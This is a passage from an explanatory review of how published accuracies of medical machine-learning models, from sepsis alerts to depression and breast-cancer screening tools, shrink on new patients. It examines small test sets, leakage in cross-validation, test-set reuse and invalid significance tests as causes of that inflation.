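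The AUC fell from 0.82 for the students to 0.57 for the national sample. The questionnaire, GPS features and kinds of model were the same, so the drop must come from the sample size, the people or both. This wasn't an external validation, because Müller and colleagues trained new models on the national sample instead of testing the students' model on it.

Students at one university lead similar lives, and a pattern that signals depression among them might disappear in a mixed population. Müller and colleagues tested this in several ways:

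- They checked how well the national model worked in 197 subgroups, defined by age, sex, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation, urban or rural home, or a pair of these. AUC had no relation to the size of the subgroup (r = −0.003), although rural groups were repeatedly among the worst.
- They trained a separate model for each subgroup with at least 50 people. If variety were the problem, these models should have done better, but their AUCs averaged 0.52 and none exceeded 0.65.
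- They grouped people by how they moved around instead of by who they were, after removing differences linked to depression. This didn't help either, and neither did using only people with plenty of GPS data.

Demographic variety therefore doesn't seem to be the cause. But these subgroups still differed greatly from the students. Young city-dwellers from across the country don't share a campus or a timetable, and skipping lectures may be a clearer sign of depression than anything in the life of a typical 30-year-old.

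Luck also partly explains the difference. If half of the 57 students had symptoms, testing another 57 would typically shift the AUC by about 0.06. The published margin of 0.03 is smaller, apparently because it measures variation across repeated splits of the same students. The 0.82 was also the highest of several results for the students, and adding step counts and demographic data lowered it to 0.72. But if the true AUC were 0.57, a result of 0.82 would be more than three standard errors too high, so luck alone is unlikely to have produced it. Testing a second group of students from the same campus would have shown how much of the 0.25 difference was overoptimism.

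The wider literature suggests that 0.57 is a normal result and 0.82 an exceptional one. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) pooled correlations from 19 studies with 2,930 people. The strongest was with total distance travelled, at −0.25, so people with more symptoms tended to travel less. The other significant correlations were between 0.10 and 0.17 in size. One earlier study of 48 students had found a correlation of −0.38 with the number of places visited, but the pooled value for that feature was −0.11.

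A correlation of −0.25 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61, if both quantities follow bell curves and half of the people count as depressed. The weaker features would give AUCs of 0.55 to 0.58. A model that combines several features could do better, but these features overlap heavily because most measure how much a person goes out. The real correlations may also be smaller, because Terhorst and colleagues found signs of publication bias and 15 of the 19 studies were too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.20.

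Schaab, Calvetti and colleagues (2024), in *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, reviewed 48 studies of undergraduates that used data from questionnaires to brain waves. Accuracies for depression ranged from 73.5% to 99.1%, and all but one of the studies tested their models only internally. The highest accuracy came from a study of 36 students and the lowest from one of 478, which fits the pattern of smaller studies reporting higher accuracies, but another study with only 34 students reported 77%.

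### Depression from voice

Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) write in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* that most earlier research on detecting depression from speech consisted of small pilot studies in controlled settings. By contrast, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and Tom, 2025) included more than 14,000 adults in the United States and Canada. Each person talked about their day for at least 25 seconds. The reference was the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire, with a score of 10 or more counted as moderate to severe depression. The study used about 10,400 recordings for training and 4,456 for testing.

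The tool had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%, an average of about 72%. It also marked 20% of cases as uncertain and recommended that a clinician assess them. If the sensitivity and specificity exclude these uncertain cases, the tool classified about 58% of everyone tested correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

Small voice studies still report higher figures. Otani and colleagues (2026) studied Brazilians who described their week in a voice message, in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*. The best model was over 91% accurate for women and 78% for men, according to Scimex's *AI may be able to detect depression from your Whatsapp voice notes* (2026). ReachMD reports that the models were trained on 86 people and tested on 74. Even if all 74 had been women, the 91% would have a standard error of about 3 points, before allowing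 for the choice of the best model.

The figure for women is about 19 points above Mazur and colleagues' average, and the figure for men is about 6 points above it. These differences don't measure overoptimism well, because the two studies used different languages, models and reference standards. Otani and colleagues tried to recognise people with a diagnosis of major depression, who tend to differ clearly from healthy volunteers. Mazur and colleagues had to put people with scores of 9 and 10 in different groups, although they may be almost equally depressed. That makes high accuracy much harder to reach, even for an excellent model.

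The results for voice are still better than those for structural brain scans. With 4,456 recordings, chance error is under 1 percentage point, so 72% is well above guessing. That figure measures agreement with a questionnaire, though, which a clinic could use instead.

### COVID-19 from coughs and speech

In 2020, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana described a model that detected COVID-19 from a forced cough recorded on a phone or computer, in *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*. Among people with an official test result, it had a sensitivity of 98.5%, a specificity of 94.2% and an AUC of 0.97. The study used recordings from more than 5,000 people.

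*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock et al., 2024) describes a much larger evaluation, carried out for the UK government. The researchers recorded coughs and speech from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive by PCR. When they analysed the recordings as earlier teams had, the AUC was 0.85. That is 0.12 below the early figure, but the participants, recordings and model all differed, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

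Their second comparison is more informative because both results came from the same data collection and used the same reference test. Infected participants were much more likely to have symptoms than uninfected ones, partly because of how the study recruited them, so a model could score well by recognising that someone sounded ill. For example, if 80% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, a model that detected only symptoms would have an AUC of 0.80. When Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected people on symptoms and other characteristics, the AUC fell by 0.23 to 0.62. This drop shows how much of the performance depended on differences other than the infection itself.

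Coppock and colleagues also found that predictions from self-reported symptoms were more accurate than predictions from the audio. This matters even if matching is too strict, because a screening tool is free to use symptoms, which do make infection more likely, but it has to be more accurate than asking people how they feel. Recruiting more people in the same way would not have exposed the problem.

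## The same model tested on new patients

Most of the later depression studies trained new models. Testing a fixed model on new patients is a cleaner comparison, but a drop in accuracy still reflects both inflation in the original figure and real differences between the two groups of patients.

Results from several hospitals can help separate inflation in the original figure from differences between hospitals. Inflation affects every comparison with the original figure equally, so differences among the new hospitals must come from the hospitals themselves or from chance. If the model falls short of its original figure at all of them, inflation is the more likely explanation, unless the original hospitals had unusually easy cases.

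### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software stores the health records of more than 325 million patients, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

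*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

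The two figures behind the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 don't measure quite the same thing, so the gap may not be due to overoptimism alone. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

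A model's measured accuracy can depend a great deal on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in one health system. For the same patients and the same scores, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used.

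The choice of patients matters even more. In 68% of those visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and fewer than 3 in 1,000 of these patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research. Under that definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for people admitted through the emergency department. A study of all visits will therefore report a much higher AUC than one of inpatients only, even with the same model.

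This makes the evidence on the first version hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues found results from 11 sites, all for inpatients, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 and a pooled value of 0.65. All were below Epic's range, which suggests that Epic's figures were inflated. But Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, later tested the same version at four health systems and included emergency patients who were never admitted. Its AUC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so it matched or beat Epic's figure in at least one health system. The model is clearly poor at predicting which inpatients will develop sepsis. It is still unknown how much of the original gap came from overoptimism and how much from differences in definitions and patients.

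Using antibiotics as a predictor was probably one flaw in the first version. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by following the doctor's judgement rather than anticipating it.

The second version, released in 2022, has held up better. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 visits. It also outperformed the first version on the same patients at all four health systems. However, each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study did not test one fixed model. The result supports Epic's method of building a local model but does not show how the untuned model would perform.

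The AUCs also leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, a cut-off that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of all sepsis cases.

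The cut-off score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also differed between sites. It was 14 at one site and 37 at another. At those cut-offs, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

### Other models from the same company

Patel and colleagues made the same comparison for several other Epic models. The outside figures below are pooled, except the one for deaths in intensive care, which comes from a single study.

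| Model | Epic's AUC | Outside AUC | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

None of the models did better on outside data than Epic had reported, but two came within 0.01 of its figures. In the Parkinson's review, eight of ten models did worse on outside data, by very different amounts. There is no standard amount that a hospital could subtract from a developer's figure.

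The individual results behind the pooled values also varied widely. The deterioration model, which predicts death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care, had AUCs from 0.63 to 0.85, with the lowest in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients.

The end-of-life model's AUC dropped partly because the patients were different. It was 0.82 in 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two much smaller groups of cancer patients. Ranking people by risk is harder when they are all seriously ill. Counting only the large general group would shrink the drop from 0.13 to 0.07.

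### Schizophrenia treatment across trials

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a drug trial. They had data on 1,513 people from five international trials that used the same symptom scale. The models used 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests.

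Each model's balanced accuracy averaged 72% on the patients it was trained on, 60% in cross-validation within the same trial, and 54% on the other four trials. Only three of the 20 pairings of a model with another trial beat chance. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 54%.

So 12 of the 18 points were lost before the models were tested on any patients from another trial. The remaining 6 are harder to explain. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that outcomes may depend too much on the context of each trial. But they had also picked the best of 400 model settings using the same cross-validation that produced the 60%, so that figure was probably a little too high.

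Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, blame the number of predictors instead. They pooled the patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the original five, and drew training and test sets at random, so differences between trials could no longer explain a poor result. With 33 predictors, the type of model that Chekroud and colleagues mainly used reached 58%. Adding 184 columns of random numbers lowered this to 54%, the same as in the original study.

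This shows that useless predictors alone can produce the failure, but they may not have caused it in the original study, where the extra predictors were real measurements and some may have been informative. A more direct check left out one trial at a time. In 16 of 18 cases, accuracy on the omitted trial was within the range expected from random splits. If trials differed as much as Chekroud and colleagues propose, more of these accuracies should have fallen outside that range.

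Hieronymus and colleagues then tested a combination of five models on three further trials not used in training. Balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 63% on held-out patients from the original 18 trials, so accuracy does not always fall when a model is tested on patients from new trials. These three trials had no placebo group and lost fewer patients, which may have made outcomes easier to predict. However, the 33 predictors had already shown promise in earlier analyses, so the test was not completely independent of earlier work.

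Results were similar in another pair of datasets. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, models trained on either 594 people with established schizophrenia or 323 people in a first episode predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% in the group they were trained on and 64% to 66% in the other group. An accuracy in the mid-60s seems to carry over to new patients, whereas the 72% described only the training data.

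Patients can also reach remission without benefiting from a drug. Among the people who stayed in the 18 trials, 36% of those on antipsychotics and 31% of those on placebo were in remission at four weeks. A model could predict remission fairly well just from how mild people's symptoms were at the start, but this wouldn't help a doctor choose a treatment.

Most psychiatric models are never tested on new patients. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* (Grzenda and Widge, 2023) cites a review in which researchers had attempted external validation for only 13.7% of 153 machine learning applications in mental health. It also describes a study by Rosen and colleagues, who took 22 published models for predicting psychosis in people at high risk and tested them on new patients. Two models reached an AUC of 0.7, and nine did no better than chance. Clinicians who rated the same patients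 reached 0.75.

### Suicide and pancreatic cancer

A model can keep its AUC in a new population and still be of little use when the outcome is rare. Suicide is the clearest example. *Role of machine learning algorithms in suicide risk prediction* (Ehtemam, Sadeghi Esfahlani and colleagues, 2024) pooled 32 AUCs and got 0.77. Small studies don't seem to have inflated this figure, since the six largest, each with more than 300,000 people or appointments, also average 0.77.

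The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the outcome, was only 10% when pooled across six studies, with values ranging from under 1% to about 60%. It was below 1% in two South Korean cohorts of 372,813 and 48,047 people, even though both models had AUCs above 0.8. In the smaller cohort, about one in 140 warnings would be correct.

Sound methods can produce such numbers. The review's pooled sensitivity was 69% and its specificity 81%. In a study with equal numbers of cases and healthy people, 78% of warnings from a model with this accuracy would be correct. If 1 person in 1,000 has the outcome, only about 0.4% of warnings would be correct. People who receive a warning would still have nearly four times the average risk, which might justify a phone call or a leaflet but is unlikely to justify a hospital admission.

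Pancreatic cancer is a rare outcome, and the AUC for predicting it also showed a real fall. Diabetes sometimes appears shortly before the cancer does, so doctors would like to know which people with new diabetes to scan. *Performance of risk prediction models for pancreatic cancer in patients with new-onset diabetes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 results and got a C-index (equivalent here to the AUC) of 0.78. Nine of the 14 studies had only internal validation.

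The best evidence comes from ENDPAC, a simple score that several groups have tested unchanged. Its C-index was 0.87 in the earliest test, on 1,561 people, and 0.69, 0.75 and 0.72 in three later tests in Israel and the United States.

Only 16 people in the earliest group had cancer, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.76 to 0.98. Chance could explain much of the drop, but probably not all of it, because the early figure is more than two standard errors above the average of the later ones. An early result this high is also more likely than one of 0.72 to attract attention and further tests.

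At the sensitivity and specificity measured in the earliest group, about 4% of flagged people would have cancer. In the largest of the later groups, 13,947 people in California, the figure is about 2%. Whether a scan is worthwhile at 2% depends on its cost and on how often early detection saves a life, neither of which a C-index measures.

### Breast screening

Early research on medical images also rarely tested models on new patients. In 2019, Xiaoxuan Liu, Alastair Denniston and colleagues searched more than 20,500 articles on deep learning and disease detection. According to Digital Health's *‘Less than one percent’ of diagnostic AI studies based on high-quality data* (2019), only 25 studies had tested a model on images from a different population, and only 14 had compared models and clinicians on the same images. In those 14, the models detected 87% of disease and correctly cleared 93%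 of healthy people, while clinicians detected 86% and cleared 91%. The models performed well, but these results did not support claims that AI greatly outperformed doctors.

Breast screening now has much stronger evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. For each woman, they could choose whether to use software that tags clearly normal images and warns a radiologist who is about to dismiss a highly suspicious one.

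Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

Those figures are adjusted. The raw detection rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it, and the raw recall rate was higher with the software (44.5 against 38.4). Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups differed. A larger share of images in the AI group had been tagged as normal by the software, which left fewer cancers to find, so some upward correction of that group's detection rate is reasonable. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method on a comparison where there should have been no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the interval around that difference extends to about 11% either way, so the check could have missed a bias as large as half of the reported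 17.6% increase.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never will. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller (5.2 compared with 4.8 per 1,000) and could be due to chance.

The study also gives some idea of how the software did by itself. The software tagged 262,055 mammograms as normal, but radiologists found cancer in 45 of those women, or 1.6% of all the cancers found. The true share missed by the software is higher, because nobody counted the cancers that the radiologists missed too.

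MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to mammography screening with AI support or with standard double reading. Its final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers and colleagues. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. Among 105,934 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

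These rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 women, a difference well within chance. The trial therefore shows that AI support is no worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher than the 73.8% in the standard group, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates. In earlier results from the trial, screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

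PRAIM and MASAI test whether screening works better with the software than without it. That is more useful to know than how a model's accuracy compares with an earlier published figure, but it doesn't measure overoptimism directly. The results also depend on the radiologists, who could overrule the software and often did. In PRAIM, they rejected about half of the warnings they saw.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation of Google's system, comes closer to testing a model alone. On 115,973 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, the system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them, though its specificity was about 1 point lower. When the researchers then ran it on live images at 12 sites, they had to reset the threshold because the data had shifted. As with Epic's second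 sepsis model, strong results didn't mean that one threshold would work everywhere.

### Why some models held up

A clear outcome probably helps a model stay accurate on new patients. A biopsy can settle whether a woman has breast cancer, and hospitals routinely record deaths and moves to intensive care, while a diagnosis of sepsis depends on the definition used. But missed appointments and pancreatic cancer are also clear outcomes, and Epic's model for missed appointments fell from 0.77 to 0.62.

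A large training set is not enough to make a model accurate on new patients. Hieronymus and colleagues increased their training set from 384 to 4,384 patients and gained 3 percentage points. Belov and colleagues trained on thousands of brain scans, but their depression models were still close to chance at new sites. Keeping a model fixed makes it easier to test but does not make it accurate. Epic's first sepsis model was fixed and did badly among inpatients, whereas its second, which each health system tuned, did well.

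A better explanation may be how directly the data reflect the outcome. A tumour is often visible on a mammogram, and abnormal vital signs are part of what it means for a patient to deteriorate. Symptoms before treatment are much less informative about who will be well four weeks later, and a person's record may not contain the reason they will miss an appointment. However, none of these studies tested this explanation, and it is easy to find such explanations once the results are known.

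The successful models are also a selected group. A company is unlikely to put a product into a trial of 100,000 women unless earlier tests went well, so the breast screening results show what good models can do rather than how a typical published model will perform.

### Medical language models

Unlike the models above, large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be used by a hospital without training on local patients, so overfitting to 50 or 100 training cases is less of a concern. But results from a small test set are just as subject to luck, a team can still try a dozen prompts and report the best, and a model that does well on written cases may do worse with patients who describe their symptoms badly.

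The evidence above also depends on a model staying the same long enough to be tested, which language models rarely do. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research 2023 to 2026*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 publications and, where they could identify the model, measured the time between its release and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026.

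Some increase was inevitable, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the average would have reached almost 33 months. They switched to newer models, but too slowly to stop the gap from growing.

The most rigorous studies tested the oldest models. Only 2.5% of the publications were randomised, controlled or prospective studies. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, and 62% of the trials that named a model used one from a discontinued family.

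Bin Tareaf and colleagues don't convincingly show that the cause is the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. Their evidence is that trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But if a trial starts with the newest model and takes two years, the developer may have dropped that model by the time the trial ends. The analysis would then count the trial among those that chose a discontinued model, when the real problem was the delay. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of current families.

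An accuracy reported in 2024 may well be too low for the model a hospital would use now, because newer models are generally more capable. It may also be too high for real patients if it comes from exam questions or tidy written cases. Repeating the test with a current model on the same cases would separate these effects, provided that the original paper identified its model. Only half of the randomised trials gave enough detail to identify the model used.

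## Experiments on small test sets, repeated tuning and selective publication

Comparing published accuracies with later ones can't fully separate inflation from real differences between patients. Researchers can remove those differences by drawing small samples from one large dataset or by simulating data for which they know the right answer. Their experiments show how chance error, which should average out, turns into an upward bias.

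### Small samples from one large dataset

Flint and colleagues, in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, started with brain scans of 934 people with major depression and 934 healthy people. A linear support vector machine (a standard classifier) was 61% accurate when they used all 1,868. That was probably close to the best accuracy possible with these scans, because 49 teams had competed on the same collection and got 60% to 65% on a large test set.

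They then imitated small research teams. For every sample size from 4 to 150, they drew 1,000 random samples, each half patients and half healthy people, and ran the same analysis on each. In one experiment they varied the whole dataset and used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each person in turn is the test set. In two others they varied only the training set or only the test set. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracies.

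| What varied | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset, leave-one-out | 10–95% | 35–81% |
| Training set only, tested on 300 people | 32–69% | 51–70% |
| Test set only, trained on 1,254 people | 35–95% | 51–79% |

(The paper's abstract gives 75% as the highest accuracy with 100 people, but its results section gives the 81% and 79% shown here.)

The bottom two rows show that a larger dataset doesn't reduce chance error if the test set stays small. A model trained on 1,254 people could still score 95% by chance when tested on 20. With 300 test people, none of the 1,000 models trained on only 20 people scored above 69%. A team that tests on 20 of its 1,000 participants therefore has as much chance error as a team that can only test 20 people. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests everyone, so a larger dataset does help there. The share of samples with an accuracy of 70% or more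 fell from 13% with 20 people to 2% with 100.

Those two shares also imply an average accuracy of about 51% with 20 people and 57% with 100, if the accuracies follow a bell curve with the spread that Flint and colleagues report. A meta-analysis of all these imaginary studies would therefore find accuracy rising with sample size, as a learning curve predicts. The "systematic misestimation" in the paper's title is a wide scatter, and Flint and colleagues acknowledge that underestimates were as common as overestimates.

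Test sets of 100 people reached 70% accuracy about 13% of the time, compared with about 4% expected for a model with a true accuracy of 61%. All these test sets came from the same 300 people, and accuracy measured on 300 people can still be a few points off. The model probably happened to do well on this group, since the range of 51% to 79% is centred on 65%.

Flint and colleagues got the same scatter from 48 other analysis pipelines and from a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans. The dummy's results show that chance is enough to produce very high accuracies. Some researchers think small studies do well because they recruit very similar patients, but that similarity can't help a classifier that doesn't use the scans. Real small studies may also have unusually similar patients.

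A large enough test set is inexpensive by the standards of medical research. If a model's true accuracy is 61%, testing it on about 160 people reduces its chance of scoring 70% or more to 1%. The 100 people that Flint and colleagues discuss are too few for that. Flint and colleagues also suggest that teams publish their models so that anyone with suitable scans can test them, which would produce large test sets without anyone having to share patient data.

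### Tuning a model on data with no signal

In autism research, reported accuracy falls much more steeply as sample size grows than chance error alone could explain. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, by Vabalas and colleagues, reviewed 55 studies published up to April 2019 that classified people as autistic or not. The median study had 80 participants. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, stronger than in any of the brain-scan or Parkinson's collections above. It was −0.64 in the 41 brain-imaging studies and −0.90 in a mixed group of nine others, so one type of data can't explain the overall correlation.

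To see whether faulty testing could cause this, they invented people. Each had 50 features made of random numbers and a label that had nothing to do with them, so the true accuracy of any model was 50%. The simulated team picked a subset of the features, tuned its classifier and measured the accuracy, with anywhere from 20 to 1,000 people. Vabalas and colleagues compared three main ways of doing this:

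- In what they call K-fold cross-validation, the team chose its features and settings using everybody, and only then split the data into ten parts to measure accuracy.
- In nested cross-validation, the team set aside one part, chose features and settings from scratch using the other nine, tested the result on the part it had set aside, and then did all of this again for each of the other parts.
- With a separate test set, the team put some people away before making any choices and used them once.

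Nested cross-validation and the separate test set gave accuracies of about 50% at every sample size. K-fold cross-validation gave accuracies well above 50%, especially in small samples, and they were still too high with 1,000 people.

Suppose a team starts with 50 features that are pure noise, keeps the 10 that differ most between the groups, and then cross-validates a simple linear model. By a rough calculation, the team will report an accuracy of about 65% with 100 people and 55% with 1,000, because it chose the features using data that included the people in each test part.

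Vabalas and colleagues also tested the two errors separately. When they selected features using all participants but tuned settings properly, accuracy was too high at every sample size. When they selected features properly but tuned settings using all participants, the bias was much smaller. The support vector machine's accuracy was significantly above 50% at 56% of sample sizes, and logistic regression's at only 2%. This ranking of the two errors may not hold for models that skip feature selection and have many more settings to tune. Using more features also inflated accuracy more, which is a concern for speech researchers who have thousands of them.

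The most useful experiment used data with a real signal. Ten of the 50 features differed between the groups by half a standard deviation, so a perfect model would classify about 79% of people correctly. With nested cross-validation or a separate test set, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off near 77% at about 700 people. With K-fold cross-validation, perfect scores were common below 60 people, and accuracy didn't rise with sample size because overfitting shrank faster than the model improved. The data and models were the same, so the difference must come from how the team measured accuracy.

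The paper cites Arbabshirani and colleagues' finding that most of the brain-scan studies in their review chose features outside the cross-validation loop. The mistake was therefore common in a related field, though the 55 autism teams may not all have made it. This mistake would also fit the Parkinson's review, where accuracy fell with study size only among studies that used cross-validation.

Cross-validation does not inherently inflate accuracy, and nesting it takes only more computer time. But nesting corrects only for choices that the computer repeats inside the loop. If a team runs a dozen nested analyses and reports the best, it has made that choice outside the loop, and the reported accuracy is inflated again.

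### Why reusing a test set can add √(t/n)

Saidi and colleagues base their correction on a theoretical result that testing on the same n people t times can inflate measured accuracy by an amount of order √(t/n).

If a team submits random guesses for 100 test cases, half of them ill, each set of guesses will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the team submits 100 sets and reports only the best, it will typically report an accuracy of about 63%. This inflation grows slowly, roughly as √(log t / n) for t sets and n test cases, so another 100 sets would add only about one point.

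The team can do far better on the test by learning from its scores. A set of answers that scored 54% matches the true answers slightly more often than chance, and so does a set that scored 46% once the team reverses every answer. If the team reverses all the sets that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote on each case, the combined answers will match about 79% of the test labels, but their accuracy on new patients will still be 50%. Each set's advantage over chance is of order 1/√n, and a vote among t sets multiplies that advantage by about √t.

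Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, describe √(t/n) as the worst case for problems with two possible answers. Hospital teams don't build models by voting among random guesses, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list ordinary practices that also make a model depend on its test set: using it to tune settings, choose features and decide when to stop training.

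These habits should usually inflate accuracy by much less than the worst case. The invented speech team from the start tried a dozen versions of a 75% accurate model on the same 30 people. If the versions made unrelated errors, the best would score about 88% on average, which is 13 points too high. But versions of one model mostly fail on the same people. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the best score would be about 6 points too high on average.

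*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that reusing test data is mostly harmless. It covers 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while the organisers keep another part for the final ranking. Entrants had a strong incentive to overfit to the scores they could see, yet even among the top entries the two scores typically differed by less than 1 percentage point. The exceptions were mostly competitions that had tiny test sets or had not split the data at random.

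These results are less reassuring for health research, where test sets can be much smaller. In the competitions scored by accuracy, the median visible test set had about 3,000 cases. If inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as Roth's later experiments also suggest for the part due to chance, inflation of 1 percentage point with 3,000 cases would become 10 points with 30. Diagnosis also usually has only two possible answers, which makes overfitting easier. Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit a benchmark with 50,000 images and 1,000 possible labels, and gained only about 3 points in 5,000 tries.

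How many test cases would make reuse safe? *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for T models that a team fixes in advance:

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it for any of the models. For an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, one model needs 738 test cases and a dozen need 1,235. These numbers are higher than the 290 from Whittle and colleagues because the formula has to cover any true accuracy and uses a cautious bound. The formula no longer holds if each model depends on earlier models' test results. The simplest fix is a fresh test set for each model, which would take nearly 15,000 people for a dozen models.

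Dwork and colleagues propose a way to reuse a test set, in which the team can access it only through a program. When the training and test results are close, the program reports only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added. The protection against overfitting depends on the size of the test set, so this method won't help a team with data from only 30 people. Such a team does better to tune with nested cross-validation and leave any test set untouched until the end.

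### Significance tests that count the same people repeatedly

Teams often use a significance test to justify choosing one version of a model over another, and most of these tests are invalid. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at papers in high-impact journals that compared models using cross-validation, which splits the data into parts called folds. They could tell which test had been applied to the results from the folds in 210 papers, and in 204 of these (97%) the test wrongly treated the folds as independent.

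In ten-fold cross-validation, the results from different folds aren't independent. Any two training sets have eight-ninths of their participants in common, and everyone in one fold's test set is also in the training sets for the other nine. An ordinary paired t-test assumes independent results, so it underestimates how much the difference between two models would vary with new participants.

Zeng and colleagues measured how often the usual tests find a difference between two models with the same expected performance. They took four datasets, including brain scans, made two copies of each sample, and scrambled the same share of labels at random in each copy. A correct test at the 5% level should find a difference at most 5% of the time. The usual tests found one about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% after 30 rounds. Repeating the rounds is good practice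 for getting a stable accuracy, but it gives the t-test 300 numbers instead of ten. This makes the result look about five times as precise, even though no people were added.

This fault makes a lucky version's advantage look statistically significant without raising any model's accuracy. That gives a team a seemingly good reason to report that version and drop the rest. Over half of the 1,875 papers that compared models did not clearly report a statistical test or a confidence interval, so many teams may be choosing on the raw figures.

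Zeng and colleagues recommend their own test, SHARP, which repeatedly splits the participants into two halves and cross-validates within each. The halves share no participants, so the two results from each split are independent, and comparing them shows how much the results really vary. SHARP kept false positives near or below 5% in nearly all their simulations. Its drawback for small studies is that each model learns from less than half of the participants (45 in a study of 100).

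### How honest studies add up to a biased literature

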